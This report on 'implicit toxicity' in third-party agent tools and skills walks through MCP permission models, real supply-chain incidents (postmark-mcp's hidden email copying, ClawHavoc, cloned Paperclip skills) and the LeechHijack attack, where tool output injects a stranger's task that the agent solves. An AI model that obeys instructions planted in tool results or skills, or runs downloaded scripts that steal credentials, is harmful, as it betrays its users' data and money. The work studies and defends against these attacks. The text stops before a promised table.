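# Implicit toxicity in third-party agent tools: harm done within granted permissions

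## How third-party tools get their authority, and what implicit toxicity means

In AI agent security, implicit toxicity is malicious behaviour by a software tool within the permissions it already has. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) coined the term in this sense and contrasted it with explicit toxicity, which breaks or enlarges those permissions. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool, calls it and reads the result until it completes the task. Many of the tools are third-party tools, meaning functions that someone other than the user or the agent's developer wrote and often hosts. Once someone has installed a malicious tool, the agent calls it because it looks useful, and the access rules allow whatever it does next, so the tool may not need to break into anything.

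That distinction is harder to apply than to state, because it depends on how a tool gets its permissions.

### One tool call

Much of the research concerns tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools through this protocol, either on the user's machine or over the network. The host is the application in which the agent runs, such as a code editor or a chat program. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather tool as its example, and a single call works as follows.

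The host requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name (`get_weather`), a one-line description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema, here with one required field for a city name or zip code. The host adds all of this to the model's context. When the user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York, the model selects a tool that seems to fit and writes a structured request with "New York" in the location field. The host sends the request, and the server runs its code and returns a short text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host passes that text to the model, which processes it together with the user's question and everything else in its context, then either answers or calls another tool.

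The model never sees a tool's code. It chooses tools by their names, schemas and descriptions, as *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises, and MCP has no built-in mechanism for verifying that these match what the server runs. The text a tool returns also shapes the agent's later actions in normal operation. For instance, the specification suggests that a shopping server return a basket identifier from one call, which the model then copies into the next. An attacker can use tool output in the same way for prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

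Shi and colleagues also use a weather tool as an example, but theirs does more than the one in the specification. Its description presents a plain query interface. The code returns the weather, but it also saves the queried city in a local usage history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query through an analytics event. The exchange above would look the same with this tool, because the model would send the same city and receive the same 72 degrees. This tool will serve as the running example.

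Agents also load skills, which are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent how to do a task. A weather skill might explain which forecast service to query and how to present the answer, and include a script that makes the query. The agent receives a skill's text, written by a stranger, as guidance to follow, whereas it receives a tool result, at least nominally, as data. Large public marketplaces distribute both tools and skills. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 tools in one MCP marketplace about a year after its launch, and more than 934,000 entries in a skills marketplace within several months.

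### Where the permissions come from

A local MCP server is an ordinary program on the user's machine. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, such servers run with the same privileges as the client, the part of the host that talks to them. Hu and colleagues note that these privileges include access to the file system, including the agent's stored memory, its collection of reference documents and the user's credentials, which are commonly stored in a plain configuration file. A weather tool needs a network connection to one forecast service, but when installed locally in the usual way, it can also read the user's passwords and API keys (the secret strings that let software log in to online services).

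Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how users grant permissions. In fully local deployments, users generally grant access to the whole agent process, not to each tool inside it, so if the agent can reach the network, every tool can too, without anyone deciding to allow it. Hosts can avoid this by running local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with minimal default privileges. The protocol's security guidance says they "should" do so, but a host that doesn't still conforms to the standard.

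Hu and colleagues note that a local tool typically cannot access the user's prompt or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent passes them as arguments. So the local weather tool may be able to open the credentials file without having access to the conversation that led to the New York query. It may still be able to read summaries of past conversations, though, since the agent's memory may contain them and is usually a file on the disk.

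A remote tool, by contrast, runs on the publisher's infrastructure, cannot open files on the user's machine and receives only what the agent sends. The weather tool, for example, receives a city name and the time of the request. But nobody outside the publisher can inspect the code. Zhang and colleagues observe that users have no administrative control over where such a tool runs and can judge it only by its output. Hu and colleagues add that static analysis, the examination of code without running it, cannot be applied to a tool available only through a closed interface. The logging in the running example is also easier for a remote tool, because it already receives the query and only has to store it, whereas the local version has to write a file and open a connection.

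Remote tools can still hold considerable authority when the user connects an account. The US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, give its tools blanket access to act on their behalf. The tools may then be able to read and write across private and public repositories, not only the one the user had in mind. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tools for summarising email that can also delete or send it.

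Granted permissions means everything the access rules allow a tool to do, whether or not the task needs it. If the weather tool reads the credentials file on a machine with no sandbox, it stays within its permissions, but the same code violates them if it finds a way to read that file from inside a sandbox that forbids it. Whether harm is implicit or explicit therefore depends on both the tool's behaviour and the access rules, and more permissive rules make more of the possible harm implicit.

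### Permitted, declared and wanted

Access control governs what a tool is allowed to do. The weather tool, for example, might be allowed to contact any network address and write files under the user's account. Its declared behaviour, as conveyed by its name, input fields and description, is narrower. It returns the current weather for a location. The user's purpose is narrower still, which is to decide whether to take an umbrella. The tool's permissions therefore allow it to record and report the query, although it doesn't declare this and the user doesn't want it.

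Shi and colleagues call the mismatch between a tool's description and its code "description-code inconsistency". A tool can act against the user's wishes even without such a mismatch. Suppose the publisher adds a sentence to the description disclosing that the tool stores queries and shares them with advertisers. The description is now accurate, but the user still does not want this and may well never learn of it, because the model, rather than the user, ordinarily reads tool descriptions. A mismatch can also be harmless. If a tool kept the last forecast for ten minutes to save a repeat request and did not declare it, hardly anyone would object.

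*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which examines agents on shared scientific supercomputers, gives the clearest treatment of the gap between what is permitted and what the user wants. In its example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. Text that an attacker has planted in a log file leads the agent to read project B's data, and the operating system records only permitted activity by a legitimate user. The agent has exceeded the authority implied by the debugging task, which is narrower than the account's standing authority. Conventional controls do not usually represent this narrower authority in a form they can enforce. Similarly, in the weather case, no one had specified in machine-checkable terms that the tool was to answer the question and keep no record of it.

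Whether a tool is malicious also depends partly on its purpose. Shi and colleagues point out that the developer of their weather tool may regard the logging as benign, as a way to support later recommendations or personalisation. The same code would be implicit toxicity if its publisher wanted to follow someone's travel plans. Reading the permissions will not show which purpose the publisher had, and reading the code may not either. There is little doubt about some behaviour, such as copying a user's private email to a stranger, but a lot of ordinary data collection is much harder to classify.

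### What the user takes on trust

Anyone who installs the weather tool relies first on the publisher being who it claims to be. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, says the standard protocol has no built-in way for a user to verify a tool's origin cryptographically. An attacker can copy a reputable tool's name and description and even list the reputable company as the provider. Despite later revisions to the protocol, the 2026 specification still warns that a server's self-reported name may not be unique and that hosts should not rely on it to tell servers apart. Public registries may not fill this gap. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* reports that nine of eleven registries accepted a trial malicious server without review, though CYFIRMA, a security vendor, appears to be citing someone else's test.

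The description comes from the same publisher. A tool definition can also include annotations, short machine-readable labels such as "read-only". The specification requires hosts to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is sensible, but the user must still decide whom to trust, and it provides no independent check on the label.

Users cannot see the code that a remote tool runs. They could in principle read a local tool's code if the publisher makes the source available, but they would still be assuming that the installed package was built from that source. Few people installing a weather tool will read the source.

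Finally, a server's tools can change after a user approves them. The specification lets a server change its list of tools over time and provides a notification for changes to the list, but this does not cover changes to the code behind a tool. After six months of normal operation, the publisher of `get_weather` could add code that reports users' queries. If the tool's description stayed the same, the protocol would not announce the change. The NSA warns that an approved server can often change its capabilities or data access without fresh approval, and that users often do not know when this happens. It also describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after the second use.

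### What approval covers

None of these four things is checked when the user approves an installation. For one-click installation of a local server, the protocol's security guidance requires the host to show the exact command that will start the program and to get the user's consent. This helps protect against a command that is itself an attack. But the command for the weather tool would only name a package and launch it. The user cannot confirm from it who published the package, whether the description matches the code, what the code does, or whether next month's version will behave like this month's. Approval still puts the granted permissions into effect, so a single decision made on very little information covers whatever the tool then does within its access.

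Under the MCP specification, there "should" always be a human able to refuse a call, and the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce either rule. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts and found that 32 had no approval step for MCP calls by default, while 7 prompted the user before ordinary calls. The sample favours popular open-source projects, so closed commercial products could behave differently.

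Even the hosts that prompt the user may not do so for every tool. VS Code, a widely used code editor and one of the seven, skips the prompt for tools marked read-only, an annotation that the server supplies. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes a similar use of annotations as legitimate if the server is trusted. A weather tool whose publisher labels it read-only could therefore run in VS Code without the user seeing a prompt. When a prompt does appear, it doesn't help much, because the user sees a request to look up the weather in New York, which is what they asked for, and approves it. Confirmation prompts can catch an agent making the wrong call, but they are poorly suited to catching a correct call to a tool from a dishonest publisher.

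### The definition and its difficulties

Zhang and colleagues define implicit toxicity as malicious behaviour that occurs "entirely within the allowed privilege scope". Their motivating case is a data-formatting tool that formats correctly but slips an unrelated problem into its reply, which the agent then solves for the attacker at the user's expense. They compare the two kinds of toxicity along five dimensions:

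| | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Breaks or escalates them | Remains inside them |
| Visible behaviour | Malicious or harmful output | Unrelated work within normal-looking replies |
| Detection | Policy or anomaly checks can find it | Looks like ordinary variation in the agent |
| Damage | Immediate corruption or data leakage | Gradual loss of computing resources and money |
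| Example | Prompt injection, system compromise | LeechHijack |

These rows can classify the same tool differently. Zhang and colleagues place data leakage under explicit toxicity, yet a leak can break no permission at all. The weather tool leaks every query it receives over a network connection it is allowed to use, so it is implicitly toxic by the row on permissions and explicitly toxic by the row on damage. The examples conflict too. Zhang and colleagues give prompt injection as their example of explicit toxicity, but their own attack returns text that the agent takes as a task to perform, which is prompt injection as the term is usually understood. The row on detection is flawed because how hard a behaviour is to notice depends on who is looking and with what instruments, and a tool should not stop being implicitly toxic because somebody has built a better detector.

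In this report, permissions alone determine whether malicious tool behaviour is implicit or explicit. It is implicit if it stays within the granted permissions and explicit if it breaks or enlarges them, whatever the type or visibility of the damage. Implicit toxicity therefore covers much more than the stolen computation that Zhang and colleagues mainly had in mind. It also includes leaked data, deleted files and unwanted messages when the permissions allow them.

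Zhang and colleagues also give a rule for how permissions pass from agent to tool. Write A for the agent, T for the tool and Cap(x) for the set of capabilities that x has. A legitimate call from agent to tool, written A → T, then has this consequence:

A → T ⇒ Cap(T) ⊆ Cap(A)

They interpret this as delegation, meaning that if the agent has network access, so does the tool it calls. As written, however, the formula only limits the tool to what the agent can do, so a tool with no capabilities would satisfy it. For the agent's network access to carry over to the tool, the inclusion would have to run the other way, at least for that capability. For a local tool running without a sandbox inside the agent's own process, the two sets are more or less equal, so the mismatch between the formula and this interpretation is harmless.

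A remote tool's authority is not even limited to what the agent has. The weather publisher's server has its own database and its own connections to third parties, which the agent never had. Zhang and colleagues in effect accept this when they describe network access in remote deployments as an inherent feature of the tool rather than something the user delegates. The rule is best read as a rough description of local tools. For those, it captures the important fact that calling a tool lets a stranger's code use the agent's authority without anyone separately deciding what that authority is for.

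### How far the term has spread

In research on language models, "implicit toxicity" already referred to the kind of veiled abusive language that toxicity filters miss, as in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023). The newer sense does not seem to have spread widely. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026), which presents a system for limiting resource abuse through MCP tools, cites the LeechHijack attack as evidence that a tool can divert an agent's computing budget without violating explicit permissions, but it does not call this implicit toxicity. The supercomputer study describes the same idea and calls such an agent "hijacked".

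Hu and colleagues instead classify malicious tools by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. They contrast these tools with traditional malware because malware often exploits a flaw in the system, while a malicious tool exploits the trust that users and agents place in it. Their categories do not separate explicit from implicit toxicity, so a tool that harvests credentials from a file it was allowed to read appears in the same scheme as one that downloads further malicious code. Most of the relevant evidence comes from researchers who do not use the term "implicit toxicity", so each of their cases has to be classified by what the tool had permission to do.

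## Cases found in use: the postmark-mcp email tool and the skill marketplaces

The clearest case of implicit toxicity outside a laboratory is postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email. In September 2025 its publisher changed it so that he received a hidden copy of every message that agents sent through it. Koi, the security vendor that discovered the change, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Security companies have since reported hundreds of malicious skills, but many delivered ordinary malware.

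### A copy of Postmark's server

Postmark is a commercial service that companies use to send email from their software. It maintains an MCP server with public code on GitHub. Postmark says that before the incident it had not published this server on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The name postmark-mcp was therefore free there, and a developer with no connection to the company took it. According to Koi, he uploaded a copy of the official code under the official name, so someone looking on npm for Postmark's server would have found his.

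ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, dates the upload to 15 September. Koi and Postmark both count fifteen early versions, which worked as the official server did. Version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September. The only change Koi found was one added line, which blind-copied every outgoing message to an outside address.

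Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first reports to 25 September and says later versions continued to copy emails. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security listing for the package, covers one of those later versions, 1.0.18. A day after the first reports, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, recorded the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards.

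The developer did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but he deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed would keep sending him email until users removed them. Postmark denied any involvement and advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

### Why the copying broke no permission

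Users had installed the tool to send email and had given it the means to do so. Many legitimate messages also use the blind copy field. No rule limited who could receive a message, so the system had no grounds for refusing one with an extra recipient. Koi similarly says that the developer exploited no flaw and that users gave him the access he used.

The agent had no way to notice the copying either. Suppose a user asks it to send an invoice to a client. The model writes a call with the client's address, a subject and the text. The server receives the call, adds the second recipient, sends the message and reports success. An approval prompt would not have helped, because it would have shown only the client's address. The copying happened entirely in the server's code, and the agent never received a request to do it. Koi confuses this slightly by suggesting that an agent would obey a tool's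 request to copy everything to a stranger, though an agent might well do so.

The copying did leave evidence in the sender's logs. Other recipients cannot see a blind copy, but the sending service still has to deliver it, so the extra address appears in those logs. Someone who checked them could have found the copying on the first day, but few people would have had a reason to check.

This is implicit toxicity because the permissions users granted did not limit whom the tool could email. If a company had allowed it to email only the company's own customers, the same line of code would have exceeded its permissions. It is also a description-code inconsistency, since the tool was still described as a way to send email to the people the user named.

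### How much email the developer received

Koi offers an estimate of the damage, which it calls a guess. The calculation runs as follows:

1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

The arithmetic is right, but each input is doubtful. Koi says the package was downloaded 1,500 times "every single week", but it had been on npm for only about ten days when the reports appeared. Paubox, a secure email vendor, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. The weekly figure therefore covers most of the downloads the package ever had, rather than a steady stream of new users.

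Downloads can also outnumber users, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and registry mirrors and security scanners fetch packages that nobody intends to run. The effect is larger for a package with so many releases in a few days, because each release gives those systems something new to fetch. Some downloads were also of the clean versions, which copied nothing unless the user later updated.

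Koi calls its estimate that 20% of downloads are active conservative, but cites no data for it. Its figure of 300 organisations also assumes that each active download belongs to a different organisation. The figure of 10 to 50 emails a day per organisation is another guess, and elsewhere in the same article Koi says agents use the tool hundreds of times a day. If the active share were 2% and the other assumptions held, the low end of the total would fall to 300 emails a day. Koi names no victim and reports no count of copied messages, so there is little basis for preferring either estimate.

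Koi also overstates what the developer could reach. It says that users gave him control of their "entire email flow", but the added line copied only messages sent through this tool, not incoming mail or mail sent by other means. The copied messages could include password resets and invoices, as Koi says.

By the dates ThaiCERT gives, postmark-mcp was clean for two days and had been copying emails for about eight days when the reports appeared. Koi warns of an assistant that copies emails to a stranger "for months", and of tools that stay legitimate for months before becoming malicious. These are reasonable warnings about what could happen, but they do not match the postmark-mcp timeline.

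The fifteen working versions spanned only two days, so users had almost no time to learn whether they could rely on the tool. They mainly trusted Postmark's name and code. Koi wonders what might have made a legitimate developer betray his users, but this developer uploaded a copy under the company's name and added the extra line two days later, which looks more like a plan from the beginning. Nobody has established his motive, and he may have had another explanation.

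### ClawHavoc

Most of the malicious skills that vendors found in early 2026 used cruder methods. They appeared on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools. Their documentation looked professional, but it listed another program as a prerequisite to install first. On Windows this was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On macOS it was Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

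This is ordinary malware, and the skill served mainly to lead users to it. If a user followed the instructions by hand, the malicious program ran outside the agent with the full authority of the user's account. Nobody had granted the skill that authority, so by the definition used here the harm was explicit. If an OpenClaw agent with unrestricted command-line access carried out the instructions itself, the harm was implicit, because the access rules already allowed the agent to run any program. Ordinary malware can therefore cause implicit harm, since the term describes whether the rules allowed the action.

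According to Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a malicious skill needs no separate malware. Nothing isolates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so the skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts without a conventional exploit. Of the 341 skills that Koi lists, only one, rankaj, was a plain example of theft within existing access. It presented itself as a weather tool. It read the file where the OpenClaw agent kept its credentials and sent the contents to a web address. Both steps were within its permissions on a machine without a sandbox.

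The other five skills outside the main campaign were closer to traditional attacks. Three directed users to a fake authentication program. Two offered what looked like working searches of a prediction market, but each search also opened a connection that let the attacker type commands on the user's machine. Users who install a search tool grant its code some authority, and this connection expanded that authority into live control by an outsider.

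Other counts of the same wave differ. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 by 2 February. According to Unit 42, Bitdefender found that about 17% of the early skills it analysed were malicious. By 16 February Koi had raised its own count to 824, but ClawHub had by then grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. These figures all come from companies and projects that look for malicious software, and although they used different samples on different dates, they all indicate a large wave. They don't measure how many users were harmed, since an attacker can produce dozens of near-identical skills that never harm anyone.

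### A skill whose linked page changed

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that a skill could become harmful after approval without any change to its text. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and the public GitHub record. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which asked users about their brand and then made them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool.

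AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The skill was added after a few days and so benefited from stars that people had given to the repository as a whole (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill told agents to set up Stitch by following the documentation at a web address that contained the product's name but was controlled by AIR. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and, by design, did nothing else.

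Hoppe read the skill and found no malicious line in it. Its instructions would have suited an honest skill for a new product. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where Google hosts Stitch. The security scanners that AIR tried also passed the skill, because they examined the submitted files but not the linked page. When Hoppe published his account in September, three months after AIR's report, the file was still publicly available.

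An agent that followed the new page read a website, downloaded a file and ran it, using only access it already had. A criminal could have used the same access to read documents or reach a company's internal systems. Such an attack might have failed on some machines, because some hosts require approval before running a command and a sandbox could have blocked the script.

AIR says that it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News points out that nobody has confirmed this and that AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR, so it adds no independent support. Whatever the number, the demonstration shows that a publisher can still decide what an agent will read after a reviewer has approved an honest set of files. The Hacker News notes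 that Anthropic's documentation already warned about this risk in skills that fetch outside pages.

### The cloned skills on skills.sh

An attacker exploited a similar gap between review and use the following month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The campaign mainly targeted users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with a set of skills for agents.

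On 2 July 2026 the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name very close to Paperclip's and copied the tool's entire source code into it. By 5 July the copied skills had appeared on skills.sh, where one already showed 2,264 installs. They were still identical to the originals. The next day the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding program, and on 11 July he placed a malicious setup guide in seven places among the skills and other files. (Zenity Labs identifies the attacker only by an account name.)

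The guide told agents to download and run a program as part of installing Paperclip. The program searched more than 100 locations for secrets, including cloud credentials and the keys developers use to log in to other machines, and sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described legitimate work and directed an agent to the setup guide only if Paperclip was missing or not running, so someone who read just the first file would have seen nothing wrong.

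The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills remained malicious for about three weeks and appeared on the registry's list of trending skills while they were. Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within twelve hours of Zenity's report. Three cases are too few to rank the registries, but they suggest that skills did not yet receive as much scrutiny as Python packages.

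The install counters for this family added up to more than 1.7 million, but Zenity Labs warns that they do not count unique users and that it does not know the number of victims. In its figures for 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Most likely, people installed the skills as a set and the registry counted each installation six times. If that pattern continued, 1.7 million would represent a little under 300,000 installations of the set, about what Zenity Labs saw on the counters of individual skills. Some of those would be repeat or automated installations, and in others the agent would never have opened the setup guide.

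As with ClawHavoc, a conventional information-stealing program took the credentials. But here the instructions addressed the agent directly, and an agent with command-line access could follow them within its permissions. The campaign also had other ways of starting the malicious program. One of them, added on 30 July, ran automatically during the installation of Paperclip. That is an ordinary supply-chain attack, which doesn't require the agent to read or decide anything. Reading the keys may not have broken any access rule on the user's machine, but an attacker who later used one to log in to a company's servers would be breaking the company's access rules.

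### How an approved tool can change

The three tools that turned bad each changed in a different place. The postmark-mcp developer issued a new release, AIR rewrote an outside page, and the skills.sh attacker altered the files behind an existing marketplace listing. Whether such a change reaches someone who has already approved the tool depends on how their system gets the tool's code.

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports an analysis by the vendor Noma Security that compares how MCP servers and skills are updated. A server configured to use the latest version fetches any new release each time the agent loads it. Skills are usually static files that users must update by hand, so Noma considers them more resistant to a publisher's change of behaviour. This is true of the file itself, but AIR's experiment, published the following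 month, showed that a static file offers much less protection when it directs the agent to a page somebody else can edit.

Choosing a fixed version of a server may not solve the problem, because most programs also rely on dependencies, and these can still change. Dependencies are packages by other authors that the installer fetches along with the program. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes one case in the laboratory of Corelight, a security vendor. An administrator's workstation was set to run one exact release of a server, and nobody changed the setting, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the ones that handled encryption and login tokens.

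This happened because the program that launched the server installed the specified release but ignored the project's list of exact dependency versions, so it chose those versions again each time it rebuilt the server's environment. None of the new code was known to be malicious, but malicious code would have run with considerable authority, because the MCP servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including one that controlled the firewall. In such a case, the server's publisher could be honest, and the harm would come from the author of a dependency or from someone who had taken over that author's account.

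Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from its laboratory and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at each launch or at each installation or build. The review shows that the laboratory case was not isolated. James Lagermann, who led the work, also told Help Net Security that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one affected server, though this evidence is anecdotal. Installing from a complete list of exact versions stopped the drift in Corelight's test, but someone has to keep that list up to date.

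Users cannot pin a remote server to one version, because the publisher can replace the code at any time. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), contributed by the vendor Ox Security, adds that a remote server may run entirely different code from its public repository.

A tool's publisher can also change. Ox analysed 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers and found that 2.3% of their 5,095 distinct host names no longer led anywhere. Six of these names belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for between $4 and $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server, and would control a tool that users had approved under its previous owner. Six is a small number, and Ox reports no actual takeover.

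### How many tools are malicious from the start

Tools that first work properly and later harm their users attract the most attention, but a larger survey by Ox Security suggests they may be the exception. Between July and October, the company examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills for its report "Plug and Pray", published in November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports the main percentages, but these are not shares of the 542,207 components, and the article often doesn't specify what they are shares of.

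| Figure | Finding | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious |
| 16% | Code that runs during installation or import | MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious |
| 26% | Prompt injection or tool poisoning | Agent skills, apparently the flagged ones |
| 0% | Code that runs during installation or import | Agent skills, apparently the flagged ones |
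| 44% | Instructions telling agents to send data out | Agent skills, apparently the flagged ones |
| 70% | A source owner Ox could find | MCP servers, either all or only the flagged ones |
| 67% | Runs on infrastructure the publisher controls | MCP servers, either all or only the flagged ones |
| 82% | Malicious in the first version Ox observed | Probably the MCP servers Ox judged malicious |

Tool poisoning here means prompt injection placed in a tool's name, description or input fields. The 82% only makes sense as a share of the components that Ox judged malicious, and the surrounding sentences suggest it covers only the MCP servers among them. If it were a share of all MCP servers, more than four in five would have been malicious from the outset, which is implausible. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of flagged servers, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how likely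 a user is to encounter one.

The figures for skills are the most relevant to implicit toxicity. If 44% of the flagged skills tell an agent to send data out and none runs code at installation, much of this activity presumably relies on access the agent already has. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of Ox says, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." It is less clear how many of these skills are malicious, because many legitimate skills also tell an agent to send data to an online service, and the 44% is only as reliable as Ox's test for flagging skills.

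Taken at face value, the 82% figure is evidence against the idea that malicious tools usually turn bad after earning trust. Some other evidence fits this. The ClawHavoc skills directed people to malware, and Koi's account gives no sign that they were ever harmless. Island, another security vendor, describes some 800 fake skills and MCP servers that led users or agents to ordinary malware through what looked like routine setup instructions. An attacker who can publish hundreds of fakes has little reason to maintain a good tool for months.

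However, a component that was malicious when first observed may not have been malicious when first published. Ox watched these components for about four months, so a server that had been clean for a year and turned malicious in June would have been malicious when Ox first observed it. In the skills.sh campaign, a survey that reached the skills on 5 July would have recorded a clean first version, but one that reached them a week later would have recorded a malicious one. Similarly, a survey of npm in late September 2025 could have counted postmark-mcp as malicious from the start unless it also examined earlier releases.

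The 67% creates a second difficulty, because when a server runs on its publisher's own infrastructure, Ox could observe the tool descriptions and perhaps the server's responses, but not the code. If such a server worked as described at first and then began storing its users' data without changing its descriptions, an outside survey would probably never flag it. The servers Ox flagged therefore probably overrepresent those that were openly malicious from the start, compared with those that changed later.

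The 82% is therefore decent evidence that most of the malicious servers Ox could detect were already malicious when it found them, but weak evidence about those it could not detect. The figure also doesn't account for how many people used each server, so a fake that nobody installs counts as much as a popular tool that starts harming thousands of users.

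## LeechHijack: a tool that makes the agent do a stranger's work

In LeechHijack, the attack for which Zhang and colleagues coined the term implicit toxicity, a tool gets the user's agent to answer questions for the tool's publisher, and the user pays for the answers. The attack steals work, whereas the people who published the malicious tools described above were mostly after email, passwords and keys. Zhang and colleagues ran it only in isolated sandboxes, against agents and tools they had set up themselves, and nobody appears to have reported it in real use.

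### How the attack works

The attacker starts by publishing a tool that does what its description says but also contains a dormant addition. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can have the tool contact a server over the internet, but cannot read the agent's memory or change a sandbox's rules.

The addition does nothing until a condition activates it, such as a particular word in the request, a certain number of earlier calls or a particular sequence of actions by the agent. Suppose the weather tool from the earlier example has an addition that activates when the user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The tool looks up the weather as usual but stores the result instead of returning it. It then contacts the attacker's server, which sends an unrelated question, perhaps about organic chemistry. The agent receives this question in place of the weather.

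The model can't reliably tell that the question isn't part of the user's task, so it works out an answer. It then typically calls the tool again, with the answer as input. The tool forwards the answer to the attacker and returns the stored weather report, which lets the agent finish the task.

| | The agent sends | The tool returns | The attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | "New York" | A chemistry question | A signal that an agent is available |
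| Second call | The answer to the chemistry question | 72°F and partly cloudy | The answer |

In the paper's notation, f(x) is what the tool ought to return when it receives the input x. An honest tool returns

R = f(x)

and the malicious version returns

R′ = f(x) + δ

where δ stands for the extra reasoning task that the attacker hands to the agent. The plus sign is informal, since nobody can add a chemistry question to a temperature. The equation doesn't describe either call on its own, because the tool returns only δ on the first call and only the stored f(x) on the second. It is a fair description of the two calls together. The user eventually gets everything an honest tool would have returned, and the agent has done δ as well.

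The attack requires no new permissions. The tool returns text, as every tool does, and uses a network connection it already has. If the host denied a local tool network access, the same attack would be explicit, because it would exceed the tool's permissions.

The questions come from a server, so the attacker can also wait until many people have installed the tool before sending any. Zhang and colleagues discuss this as a likely way for the threat to grow. As in AIR's experiment with the linked page, the harmful text is not in the tool when a reviewer looks at it.

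Hu and colleagues describe a more direct theft of computation, where the tool's own code runs heavy workloads on the user's processor or graphics chip and slows the agent down. This requires the tool to run locally, on a machine powerful enough to be useful to the attacker. LeechHijack instead gives the attacker the output of the user's model, which may be running in a data centre that neither the attacker nor the user owns.

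### How Zhang and colleagues tested it

Each trial combined a task for the user with a task for the attacker. The user's tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants in which many questions need web searches and several steps, and GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The attacker's tasks were random questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that covers 57 subjects.

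The models were DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of deployment: fully local, fully cloud-hosted, and a hybrid in which the tools ran on remote servers. They used the agent program OpenManus for the local and cloud-hosted deployments, and two others, Pydantic-AI and OWL, for the hybrid. All four models ran in the local deployment, but only DeepSeek ran in the others.

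Newer versions have replaced all four models, so the results are best treated as historical. No one appears to have independently replicated them on later models, though other researchers have tried related attacks on those models.

### What the user pays

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. With DeepSeek on GAIA, a normal run used 113,906 tokens on average, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. Each stolen question used another 8,888:

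8,888 ÷ 113,906 ≈ 7.8%

The figures for all four models on GAIA, in the local version of OpenManus, were as follows.

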